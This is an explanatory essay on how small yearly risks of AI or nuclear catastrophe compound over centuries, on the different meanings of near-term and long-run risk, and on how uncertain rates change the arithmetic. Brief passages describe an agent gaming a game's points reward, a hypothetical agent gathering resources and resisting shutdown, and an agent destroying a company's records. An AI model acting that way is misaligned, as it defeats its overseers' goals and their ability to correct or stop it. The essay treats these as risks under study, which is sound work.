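# Small yearly risks of AI catastrophe over long periods, and the choice between near-term and long-run risks

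## What is being added up, and what is being compared?

Researchers usually state the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) as a probability of catastrophe within some period, such as a year or a century. A risk that looks tolerable for one year can become very large over many years. Some writers infer that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe sooner or later, and that the long-run dangers therefore deserve attention first. Others would start with the harm that AI does, or soon will do, in workplaces, markets and public institutions. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe" and "long-run".

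### The argument and its premises

In its simplest form the argument is short. Each year carries some chance of an AI catastrophe. The years are many. So a catastrophe is nearly certain in the end, and so the long run matters most. Most of the assumptions are missing from that version. Written out, there are five:

1. The risk recurs. Each new year brings a new chance of catastrophe.
2. The yearly chance does not fall towards zero as time goes on.
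3. The years are roughly independent, so that the outcome of one does little to settle the outcome of the next.
4. The horizon is long, running to centuries or millennia.
5. Action in the present can change the total.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that catastrophe is almost certain eventually. They don't support any advice about what to do, because there is no reason to work on a danger that nobody can reduce. Such advice also requires premise 5, and arguably a comparison with what else the same effort could achieve. Any of the five premises could be false even if the others are true, so each should be tested separately.

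Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer known for helping to invent public-key cryptography, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman argued that deterrence is a gamble because it requires weapons to be always ready for use and relies on nobody ever using them. Elsewhere, Hellman treated each of the sixty-six years of the deterrence era as a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war. The coin is a convenient model because the risk recurs every year and each toss is independent of the others. Hellman acknowledged, however, that sixty-six tails in a row reveal little about the probability of heads. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* concludes that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. This conclusion depends on a condition the paper gives in parentheses, that the yearly likelihood is "nondecreasing".

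Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has given the best-known AI version. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), the host asks him how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asks over what period, and they settle on a hundred years. He then compares controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He says developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a bug on the first try, then keep it bug-free for a century or more. Yampolskiy (2019) had already used computer security to make the same point, arguing that every security system eventually fails and that one failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

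His answer on the podcast combines the danger that developers fail to get the software right on the first try with the danger that they fail to keep it right over a hundred years. Adding up risk across years makes sense only for the second danger, because developers face the first only once. Someone could accept that the first is terrifying while doubting that much risk remains afterwards.

*Designing for perpetual control*, a forum post that starts from Yampolskiy's analogy, focuses on the risk that recurs. It describes a machine that keeps learning and so keeps changing its own internals. If only a tiny fraction of the possible paths of change are safe, the machine should eventually leave them. Engineers can add mechanisms that correct the drift, but the post argues that these would also fail in a sufficiently complicated world. It doesn't estimate how small the safe fraction is or how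 fast a machine would drift out of it, so the failure could take ten years or ten thousand. A reply on the same page argues that humanity is also a machine that never stops learning, and that by the same logic it has a growing chance of destroying itself. If the reply is right, risk also accumulates in a world without advanced AI, and the total risk with AI should be compared with that total rather than with zero.

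### Period risk, cumulative risk and existential catastrophe

*Period risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a particular period, such as a year or a century, given that none has happened before. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that it happens at least once over many periods.

Floods are a familiar example of the difference between period risk and cumulative risk. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* that a "100-year flood" is one with a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. The name misleads people into expecting such floods to come a century apart. A house on land with that risk has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The 1 per cent is the period risk and the 26 per cent is the cumulative risk. The cumulative risk is slightly below 30 per cent because some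 30-year periods contain more than one flood.

The same example shows how a period risk can change. Building on open ground, new flood controls and long-term shifts in climate all alter the yearly chance of a flood, so, as USGS points out, the 100-year flood of the past may not be the 100-year flood today. A homeowner who calculated a thirty-year risk from a constant 1 per cent yearly chance would be wrong if the town built a levee in year five.

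A third quantity is the part of the total risk that action today can change. Suppose a levee stops every flood for ten years and then crumbles. The family's risk over the mortgage falls from 26 per cent to about 18 per cent, because twenty exposed years remain. So a cumulative risk can be large even when people today can do little to reduce it. People who quote the total risk for a thousand years of AI seldom mention how much of it anyone alive could remove.

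The flood analogy is weak in two respects. Hydrologists estimate the 1 per cent from yearly peak flows at thousands of measuring stations, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The catastrophe at issue here can also happen only once, whereas a house can flood repeatedly.

That catastrophe is an *existential catastrophe*: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition follows the philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, whose versions Kasirzadeh (2024) presents together in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Its second half matters a good deal for AI. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that extinction does not cover all the cases, because analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that people would survive but that would be similarly bad. One such outcome would be Yampolskiy's scenario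 in which humans are kept safe and alive but have no more say over their future than animals in a zoo.

The wider definition makes counting harder. The date of an extinction would be clear, but people could disagree for generations about whether a loss of potential was permanent. Estimates of extinction alone and of existential catastrophe also measure different things, so one can't be converted into the other by changing the number of years it covers.

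### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-run"

In their most literal sense, "near-term" and "long-term" describe when the harm falls, such as next year or in three centuries. They can also describe when the cause begins, which can be long before anyone suffers, or how capable the AI has to be. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts definitions of this last sort from the risk researcher Seth Baum, under which near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to being built, while long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Those definitions contain no dates, so "long-term" AI could arrive soon. Finally, the words can describe how certain the evidence is, with "near-term" for problems that researchers understand fairly well and "long-term" for more speculative ones.

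Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared published definitions and found that a single author might define "near-term" by date and "long-term" by capability. They proposed separating capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity (the size of the harm), and stressed that each is a matter of degree. Their list leaves out when a cause begins, which matters to anyone deciding what to do this year because a process already under way may be easier to stop now than later.

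One of their own examples is near-term in some of these senses but perhaps not in others. AI services that depend on large amounts of personal data may be changing what people regard as private. This problem is near-term by cause and capability, because the cause is at work today and the systems are ordinary ones. It may not be near-term by date of harm, since the worst harm might fall decades from now, on a generation that has grown used to surveillance and lacks the means to undo it. It is only partly near-term by certainty, because the collection of data is plain to see but the lasting change in norms is a conjecture. An uncontrollable agent could show nearly the opposite pattern. It might require systems far more capable than present ones and still do its damage within a few years, if progress were fast.

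Confusion between these meanings has already spoiled at least one exchange. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. The AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance, which a survey about dates could not settle.

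Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) mixes several of the meanings when it advises dealing with "more urgent" risks first. Part of its case, made in July 2025, is that generally intelligent systems seemed remote and progress showed signs of slowing. Later systems have made that part out of date. The claim that present harms deserve a share of limited resources does not depend on it and has to be judged separately.

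The numbered argument adds up risk over years, so it uses "long run" in only one of the four senses, to refer to when harm occurs. It does not single out advanced AI over today's AI, or speculative dangers over documented ones. A reader who concludes from "most of the risk lies in later centuries" that "work on superintelligence should come first" has switched to a different sense of "long run".

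### Two families of risk

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions harm them. The usual worry is about an *autonomous agent*, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The problem starts when developers specify the goal badly. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it went round in circles collecting points instead. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a far more capable agent acting in the real world might find that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. People who tried to switch it off would then be in its way. Kasirzadeh sets out two theses behind this fear. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable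 system need not have benevolent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, including self-preservation, are useful for very different goals.

Harm in the other family needs no agent with a bad goal. *Industrial risk* is harm that comes from how companies and governments build AI into production and the economy, from accidents to industries that stop serving people. *Systemic risk* comes from the way many systems and institutions interact, rather than from one faulty system. If many trading firms run programs that sell when prices drop, the market may crash even if each program works exactly as its owner intended. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of social risk from AI that researchers have studied at length: lack of accountability, unfair bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and threats to political, economic and environmental stability. *The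 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes slower changes among systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power and "enfeeblement", in which people lose the ability to manage without the machines.

The two families overlap. Companies use autonomous agents, and an economy that runs on them could slip out of human control without any one agent rebelling. *The AI Risk Spectrum* separates deliberate misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, from both misaligned systems and systemic harm. In a comparison of the two families, misuse counts towards the *background risk*, the period risk from all sources other than the one under discussion.

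### Two comparisons under one name

The cause of an AI harm and its severity are separate matters. Loss of control may or may not be existential, and the same is true of industrial or systemic harm. Many people nonetheless treat loss of control as the existential danger and industrial or systemic harm as the lesser, everyday one. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said in an interview that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru because hers were not "existentially serious".

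| | Existential | Serious but not existential |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control of agents** | An agent gathers resources and defeats every attempt to stop it | An agent destroys a company's records before its operators shut it down |
| **Industrial and systemic harm** | Repeated disruptions weaken institutions until a shock brings a collapse without recovery | Automation puts many people out of work, and most later find other jobs |

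The lower left cell is the contested one. Kasirzadeh defends it as accumulative risk, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how an automated economy could end there without a rogue agent. If they are right, either family can cause an existential catastrophe, and asking which is more likely to do so compares causes at equal severity. Choosing whether to work on existential dangers or on serious harms that people would survive is a different comparison, and it involves judgements about the value of the future that the first does not. Comparing extinction by a rogue agent with biased hiring software changes both cause and severity. The result cannot show that agents matter more than industry, because the difference in severity alone might explain it.

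Harms that people survive can also add to the total existential risk. Stix and Maas argue in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that near-term issues are likely to affect how vulnerable society is to the dangers of later, more advanced systems. A country whose institutions have lost public trust may respond badly when an AI agent escapes human control. In that case, the institutional damage counts in both totals, once for the suffering it causes and once for what it adds to the period risk.

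A long horizon enlarges both sides of the comparison. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the probability that it has happened grows over time, while lesser harms recur and grow in number. In a thousand years of river records, for example, USGS would expect about ten 100-year floods. Wrongful arrests or market crashes at a steady yearly rate would also accumulate over the centuries.

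## How do small yearly probabilities add up over long periods?

The 26 per cent chance of a flood during a thirty-year mortgage comes from the chance that the house stays dry throughout. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of staying dry in any one year is 0.99. If the years are independent, the chance is 0.99 × 0.99 over two years and 0.99^30, or about 0.74, over thirty. The chance of at least one flood is therefore about 26 per cent.

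The same steps work for any period risk p that stays constant over n periods:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The philosopher David Thorstad applies this formula to existential catastrophe in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), using a century as the period. The period could also be a car trip or a single run of an AI agent, as long as p is the risk for that period.

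### A constant yearly risk

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. So (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718, and the cumulative risk is close to 1 − e^(−pn). This formula is exact when p is a hazard rate, which treats time as continuous. It also shows that the cumulative risk depends almost entirely on the product pn, so ten times the yearly risk for a tenth of the time gives nearly the same cumulative risk.

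When the yearly probability p times the number of years n is well below 1, the total probability is roughly pn. Hellman uses this approximation in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, where a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war becomes roughly 1 per cent over ten years and 10 per cent over a hundred. Over longer periods, multiplying overstates the total. A 1 per cent yearly risk adds up to 87 per cent over two hundred years, whereas multiplying would give 200 per cent.

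The average wait for a catastrophe is 1/p years. This is the sum of the chances of reaching each successive year without one, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)^2 and so on. The half-life, the time by which a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened, is shorter, at about 0.69/p years, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Average wait | Half-life |
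|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | almost exactly 100% | 100 years | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.995% | 1,000 years | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 10,000 years | 6,931 years |

In every row, the chance that the event has happened is about 63 per cent when the number of years equals the average wait. An event with an average wait of a thousand years therefore has about a 37 per cent chance of not happening within a thousand years.

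The formula can also be rearranged to give the constant yearly risk that produces a total risk of P over n years, which is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century, about one in six, is equivalent to 0.18 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly over the hundred years, though the estimate does not require an even spread.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hellman uses the backward calculation to check guesses about the risk of nuclear war. He rejects 1 per cent a day as far too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year (the formula gives 97 per cent). He rejects one in a million a year as too low, because deterrence would then work for about a million years, which he thinks is far too optimistic given the record of near misses. But he limits his own estimate to the next year, because he expects events to change the risk over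 longer periods.

Thorstad applies the same check to a much longer period, using Bostrom's scenario in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting that long. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, and the formula gives 1.8.) Ord's one in six is roughly ninety thousand times higher. A very long future at constant risk would therefore require the risk per century to be far lower than almost anyone thinks it is in the present century.

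### The Stern Review's 0.1 per cent

The best-known use of a constant yearly extinction risk comes from economics. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, declined on ethical grounds to give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. It did discount future welfare for the possibility that humanity would go extinct, and put the chance of that at 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, so a benefit 100 years away counts for about 90 per cent as much as the same benefit today.

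*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising Thorstad's work, applies the Review's rate to thousands of years. At that rate, humanity would have a 99.3 per cent chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The arithmetic is right, since 0.999 to the power of 10,000 is about 0.000045. The essay accepts the figure for one century as plausible, if depressing, but considers the survival chances over thousands of years much too low. People have already been farming for about 10,000 years, though for nearly all of that time they had no weapon that could threaten the species.

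According to the same essay, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is 99 per cent instead of 90. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37 per cent, about eight thousand times higher than at the Review's rate. An assumption that makes little difference over a century can therefore decide the result over 10,000 years, and no one has good enough evidence to tell 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent.

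### When the risk changes

Few dangers keep the same yearly risk for centuries. If the risk is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of getting through n years is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) … (1 − pₙ)

Each period risk already assumes that no catastrophe has happened before, so this product is exact even if the years are not independent.

Whether catastrophe still becomes certain in the end depends on the sum of the yearly risks. The chance that it never happens, however long the world goes on, is above zero if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1.

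The proof starts from the fact that 1 − p is never larger than exp(−p), so the chance of surviving n years is at most exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)). If the sum grows without limit, this upper bound falls to zero, and so does the chance of survival. If the sum is finite, there is some year after which all the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in those remaining years can't exceed the sum of their risks, so humanity has at least an even chance of surviving them all. Only a finite number of years come before that point, and each offers some chance of survival, so the product of all the yearly survival chances is above zero.

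If a yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 2 per cent of its own value every year, to 0.98 per cent, then 0.96 per cent, and so on, the yearly risks sum to 0.01/0.02, or one half. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is then about exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival together gives the same answer. The cumulative risk reaches 35 per cent in the first century and rises by only about 4 percentage points after that.

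By contrast, if the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even though the risk approaches zero. Suppose the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second and 1/102 in the third, so that it has halved after a century and dropped to a tenth after nine. The chances of surviving each year are then 99/100, 100/101, 101/102 and so on. When we multiply these, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving n years is 99/(99 + n), which approaches zero as n grows.

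| How the yearly risk moves | No catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 2% of itself each year | 64.7% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| 1/100, then 1/101, 1/102 … | 49.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1% … | 94.9% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 0 |

The bottom row shows why we should not put too much weight on whether a catastrophe ever happens. The risk again falls as 1/t, but the decline starts earlier. The sum is still infinite, so catastrophe is certain in unlimited time, but it would not become more likely than not for about 10^30 years, and the risk is very small in any period that people could plan for. Over ten thousand years, humanity would be much safer in that world than in the one where the risk falls by 2 per cent a year, although only the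 latter offers any chance of lasting safety.

Premise 2 of the argument for eventual catastrophe, that the yearly chance does not fall towards zero, is therefore stronger than necessary. Catastrophe still becomes nearly certain if the risk falls towards zero slowly enough. The "nondecreasing" likelihood in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* is an even stronger condition. It excludes a risk that drops by nine-tenths and then stays constant, which also leads to near certainty but takes ten times as long.

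In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) model how a yearly risk of nuclear war adds up when that risk can fall over time. If it falls by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the initial risk. If it doesn't fall, that probability approaches 1. The same happens if the risk keeps falling but each percentage cut is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion. For instance, suppose a 1 per cent yearly risk falls by a fifth in the first year, and each later percentage cut is four-fifths as large as the one before. The yearly risk levels off at about 0.35 per cent, so the probability of war still approaches 1 over time.

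The political scientist Joseph Nye, in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), quotes a more hopeful calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the probability for all time is 5 per cent. Garwin gets this by adding the yearly probabilities (0.01/0.2), which slightly overstates the exact figure of 4.9 per cent. Nye also reports that supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons often reply that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true of the yearly risk, but if a 1 per cent risk halved every year, the total for all time would be just under 2 per cent, so a risk that never reaches zero need not make war inevitable.

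All of these examples assume a rate of decline, and that assumption needs a defence. In a discussion under *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts Thorstad based on his paper, a commenter found the constant rate of risk confusing and proposed splitting the future in two. In the commenter's example, humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving for a billion. Raising the first figure to 1.01 per cent, a relative improvement of 1 per cent, adds one in a hundred million to the chance of surviving the whole billion years. At a constant rate, even a total chance of one in a hundred million would require the extremely low risk that Thorstad calculated.

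Thorstad answered that a constant rate may work as a rough average if risk doesn't vary much between centuries, but is a bad idea if it does. He also asked for an argument that risk will decline. On a standard account, technology drives existential risk and is advancing quickly, which would suggest that risk is rising. He added that assigning a probability to a model is not an argument for it. That seems right, and it applies to the constant rate too, since assuming one is also a forecast about risk in the year 5000.

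### Years that are not independent

Estimating a single risk for a typical year and compounding it a hundred times assumes that the years are independent, although the product of yearly risks does not itself require that assumption. Nye objects to the coin-toss comparison for this reason. He thinks human affairs are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next. He argues that the probability of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. He allows that a purely accidental war might fit the coin-toss model, but notes that such wars are rare.

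If a crisis frightens governments into taking precautions, the risk in later years falls. Risks can also be positively correlated, so that bad years cluster while the average yearly risk stays the same. Suppose that each decade has a one-in-ten chance of being tense, and that the yearly risk of war is 10 per cent in a tense decade and zero in a calm one. Before anyone knows which decades will be tense, the risk in any given year is 1 per cent. The risk of war over a century is then 49 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the years were independent.

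The total risk is lower when dangerous years cluster together, because a tense decade often contains several occasions for war, and one war is enough to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, for the same number of floods in a century, fewer houses flood at least once if some flood twice in the same wet spell. In the extreme case, where the event happens either every year or never, a 1 per cent yearly risk is still 1 per cent after a hundred years. Uncertainty about the true yearly rate has a similar effect, because the same unknown rate applies to every year.

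Compounding an average yearly risk as if the years were independent tends to overstate the total risk when dangers cluster, and can understate it when bad years are spread more evenly than chance would produce. A 1 per cent yearly risk could add up to at most 100 per cent over a century, and only if the catastrophe were certain to happen in exactly one of the hundred years.

### Risks from several sources

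AI is one of several dangers, and their yearly risks have to be combined before being compounded over many years. Humanity survives a year only if it survives every danger. If two dangers are independent and have yearly risks a and b, the total risk for the year is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). This is almost exactly a + b when both risks are small, while hazard rates can be added directly.

Thorstad adds biological and other risks together, assuming for simplicity that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. This simplification is harmless for yearly figures but matters a little for the large per-century figures common in this field. For example, two independent risks of 10 per cent combine to 19 per cent, not 20.

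Other sources of risk also affect how likely any one source is to cause a catastrophe in the long run. Suppose the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1 per cent from AI and 0.9 per cent from everything else (the background risk). If AI were the only risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe would pass 99.99 per cent within ten thousand years. But an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so if both risks stay constant, the chance that AI will be the cause is only one in ten. An AI catastrophe is nearly certain in the long run only if the AI risk stays steady and the background risk is either much lower or on course to fall away.

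The same example shows that removing one source of risk may change the total very little. Without the AI risk, the total risk over a century would fall from 63 to 59 per cent, and over a thousand years it would stay above 99.9 per cent.

One source of risk can also increase another. If a war leads governments to deploy untested AI systems, the AI risk that year goes up. People who estimate each danger separately, assuming an otherwise normal world, will miss this added risk. If a war specialist and an AI specialist both include it, adding their estimates may count it twice.

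### How people judge repeated risks

Most people do not compound risks in their heads, and the way a risk is divided up affects how they respond to it. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, studied this in driving, at a time when few American motorists wore seat belts. It estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Each safe trip rewards the driver for not wearing a belt. Over fifty years of driving, or 40,000 trips, however, these risks compound to about a 1 per cent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury.

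The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon's newspaper and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read the risks for a single trip, and the other read the risks for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people (10 per cent) expected to change their use of seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39 per cent expected to use them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the single-trip group and 78 per cent in the lifetime group.

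These differences can't all be due to the arithmetic, because the two groups also read opposing statements about seat belts. The single-trip group read that wearing them was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". When participants later saw both versions, 80 per cent found the lifetime one more convincing. This is better evidence that the longer view persuades people, but those versions also included the opposing statements.

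Slovic and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which players ran a farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each hazard had the same expected loss (its probability times the size of the loss) and the same $500 premium. Among the players, 73 per cent insured against a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980. Only 33 per cent insured against a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. Standard economic theory predicts roughly the reverse, since people should most want to insure against losses they could not bear. The researchers found they could get people to insure against rare threats by having them consider a longer period.

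It is less clear whether the longer view changes behaviour. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) turned the lifetime figures into radio and television messages, which told people that one in three of them would be seriously injured in a car at some point. They assigned 285 people to eight groups. Some heard or saw a version of this message, while the comparison groups got a seat-belt film without the statistics, a film on drunk driving or nothing. Attitudes and self-reported belt use improved, most in the group that received both the radio and television versions. In that group, the share of people reporting more frequent use exceeded the share reporting less by 28.5 percentage points.

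But the drunk-driving film, which had nothing to do with belts, produced a gain of 13.9 points, more than either of the lifetime-risk radio messages. Observed belt use rose sharply over the period, but the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message. They suspected that taking part in the study, and the way they had watched people's cars, contributed to it. There is fairly good evidence that compounding changes what people say, but only weak evidence that it changes what they do.

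Seat belts are also an unusually good case for the longer view, because the risk per trip is well measured and fairly stable, and a driver can act on it every trip. Where those conditions are missing, people who think in long periods can overestimate the risk. Nye recalls that the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared in 1960 that nuclear war within ten years was "a mathematical certainty". Even a 99 per cent chance over ten years requires a risk of 37 per cent every year. President Kennedy reportedly put the danger during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 per cent, so Snow's forecast required something like a Cuban crisis every year. Nye's account of the case for abolition contains a smaller error. It says that a 1 per cent chance of war in forty years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years, but compounding gives 87 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 18,000 years.

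Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years* quotes David Gross, who puts the risk of nuclear war at 2 per cent a year and says that people's chances of living another fifty years are "very small". At that rate, the chance of fifty years without a nuclear war is 36 per cent, and some people would survive a war.

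## What changes when the yearly risk is unknown?

Nobody knows the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters disagree widely about it. People with several candidate figures often average them and then compound the average, which can give a badly wrong result over long periods.

Suppose the yearly risk is either 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, with even odds, and never changes. If it is 1 per cent, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years is 0.004 per cent. If it is 0.001 per cent, the chance is 99 per cent. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is the average of the two, 49.5 per cent. That is about 75 times the 0.7 per cent found by averaging the yearly risks first, to about 0.5 per cent, and compounding that over 1,000 years. Averaging first gives the wrong answer because the yearly risk is not 0.5 per cent in either case.

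Averaging the possible yearly rates first understates the chance of survival whenever the true rate is constant but unknown. As the yearly risk rises from zero, the chance of long survival drops steeply at first and then flattens out near zero. For any curve of that shape, the average of two points on the curve lies above the curve at their midpoint (a case of Jensen's inequality). Over ten years the error hardly matters, since averaging the rates first gives a cumulative risk of 4.9 per cent and averaging the chances of survival gives 4.8 per cent.

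### Why the effective rate falls

If half of 2,000 worlds have a yearly risk of 1 per cent and the other half 0.001 per cent, the first-year risk for a world picked at random is the average, 0.5 per cent. After a century, about 366 of the high-risk worlds and 999 of the low-risk ones remain. High-risk worlds then make up 27 per cent of the survivors, so the yearly risk for a randomly chosen survivor has dropped to 0.27 per cent. After 500 years, about seven high-risk worlds remain and that risk is below 0.01 per cent.

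The dangerous worlds ended in catastrophe, so anyone still alive has good evidence of living in a safe one, even though no world became safer in that time. The 2,000 worlds represent a person's uncertainty about the one real world.

The same pattern appears in hardware. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) points out that a fleet of hard drives with different but constant failure rates shows a falling rate overall, because the weaker drives fail first. Someone looking only at the whole fleet might wrongly conclude that drives get more reliable with age. Survival figures alone can't distinguish individual improvement from the early loss of weaker members, as *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) notes about death rates that fall as young individuals develop. So a long period without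 catastrophe would not show that humanity had made itself safer, because the risk might have been low all along.

The falling rate lowers the cumulative risk but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 50.5 per cent instead of 99.3 per cent. Nearly all of that 50.5 per cent comes from the high-risk case, and the calculation doesn't change the even odds of that case today. Survivors a century from now could reasonably lower those odds to 27 per cent, but people today don't yet have the evidence of that century's survival. Someone who gave the high-risk case only a one-in-ten chance would still estimate a cumulative risk of about 11 per cent over the thousand years.

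### What Weitzman and Sozou proved

The economist Martin Weitzman reached the same result in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), where he studied how to value costs and benefits centuries away, such as those of climate change, when future interest rates are unknown. At a constant interest rate r, a dollar paid in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. The chance of surviving t years at a constant hazard rate r is also e^(−rt), so the same mathematics applies to both.

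Weitzman's main point is that one should average these discount factors, and not the rates themselves. If rate r₁ has probability p₁, rate r₂ has probability p₂ and so on, the effective rate at time t is a weighted average of the possible rates, in which the weight of each rate is proportional to

pⱼ × e^(−rⱼt)

The weight of a high rate shrinks faster than that of a low one. Every other weight eventually goes to zero relative to that of the lowest rate with any chance of being true, so the effective rate falls towards that lowest rate. Weitzman also showed that, when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under the current weights, so it falls quickly when the possible rates differ widely.

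This theorem describes the rate that applies if humanity survives, and does not imply that survival is likely. Suppose someone gives the 0.001 per cent case a probability of 1 per cent instead of 50 per cent. The effective rate still ends up at 0.001 per cent, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only about 1 per cent.

Uncertainty about the distant future doesn't reduce the effect of a known risk in the near future. Weitzman describes a case in which the interest rate is known until some date and uncertain afterwards, and ordinary compounding applies until that date. Similarly, a yearly risk known to be 1 per cent for the next two centuries would compound in full over that period, no matter how low the risk might be afterwards.

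The theorem also holds only if the uncertainty lasts. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that used two centuries of American interest rates, supports lower long-term rates when future rates are both uncertain and highly correlated over time. Weitzman accepted a similar limit. If rates tend to return very slowly to a common average, his result holds for distant centuries but fails for more distant millennia.

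In the example with even odds, the chance of surviving 1,000 years depends on how often a coin toss sets the yearly risk. The chance is 49.5 per cent if one toss fixes the risk for good, about 2 per cent with a new toss every century, and 0.7 per cent with a new toss every year. Compounding the average risk also gives 0.7 per cent, so that method is correct for a risk that varies at random from year to year but wrong for a fixed, unknown risk.

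Weitzman's theorem gives the long-run limit of the effective rate. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) describes how the rate approaches that limit, while explaining why people and animals discount delayed rewards as they do. A reward is worth less if something may prevent its arrival. If the hazard is known and constant, the reward's value should fall exponentially with the delay, but in experiments people behave as if the hazard were lower at longer delays.

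*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, since the stranger might not come back. If the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

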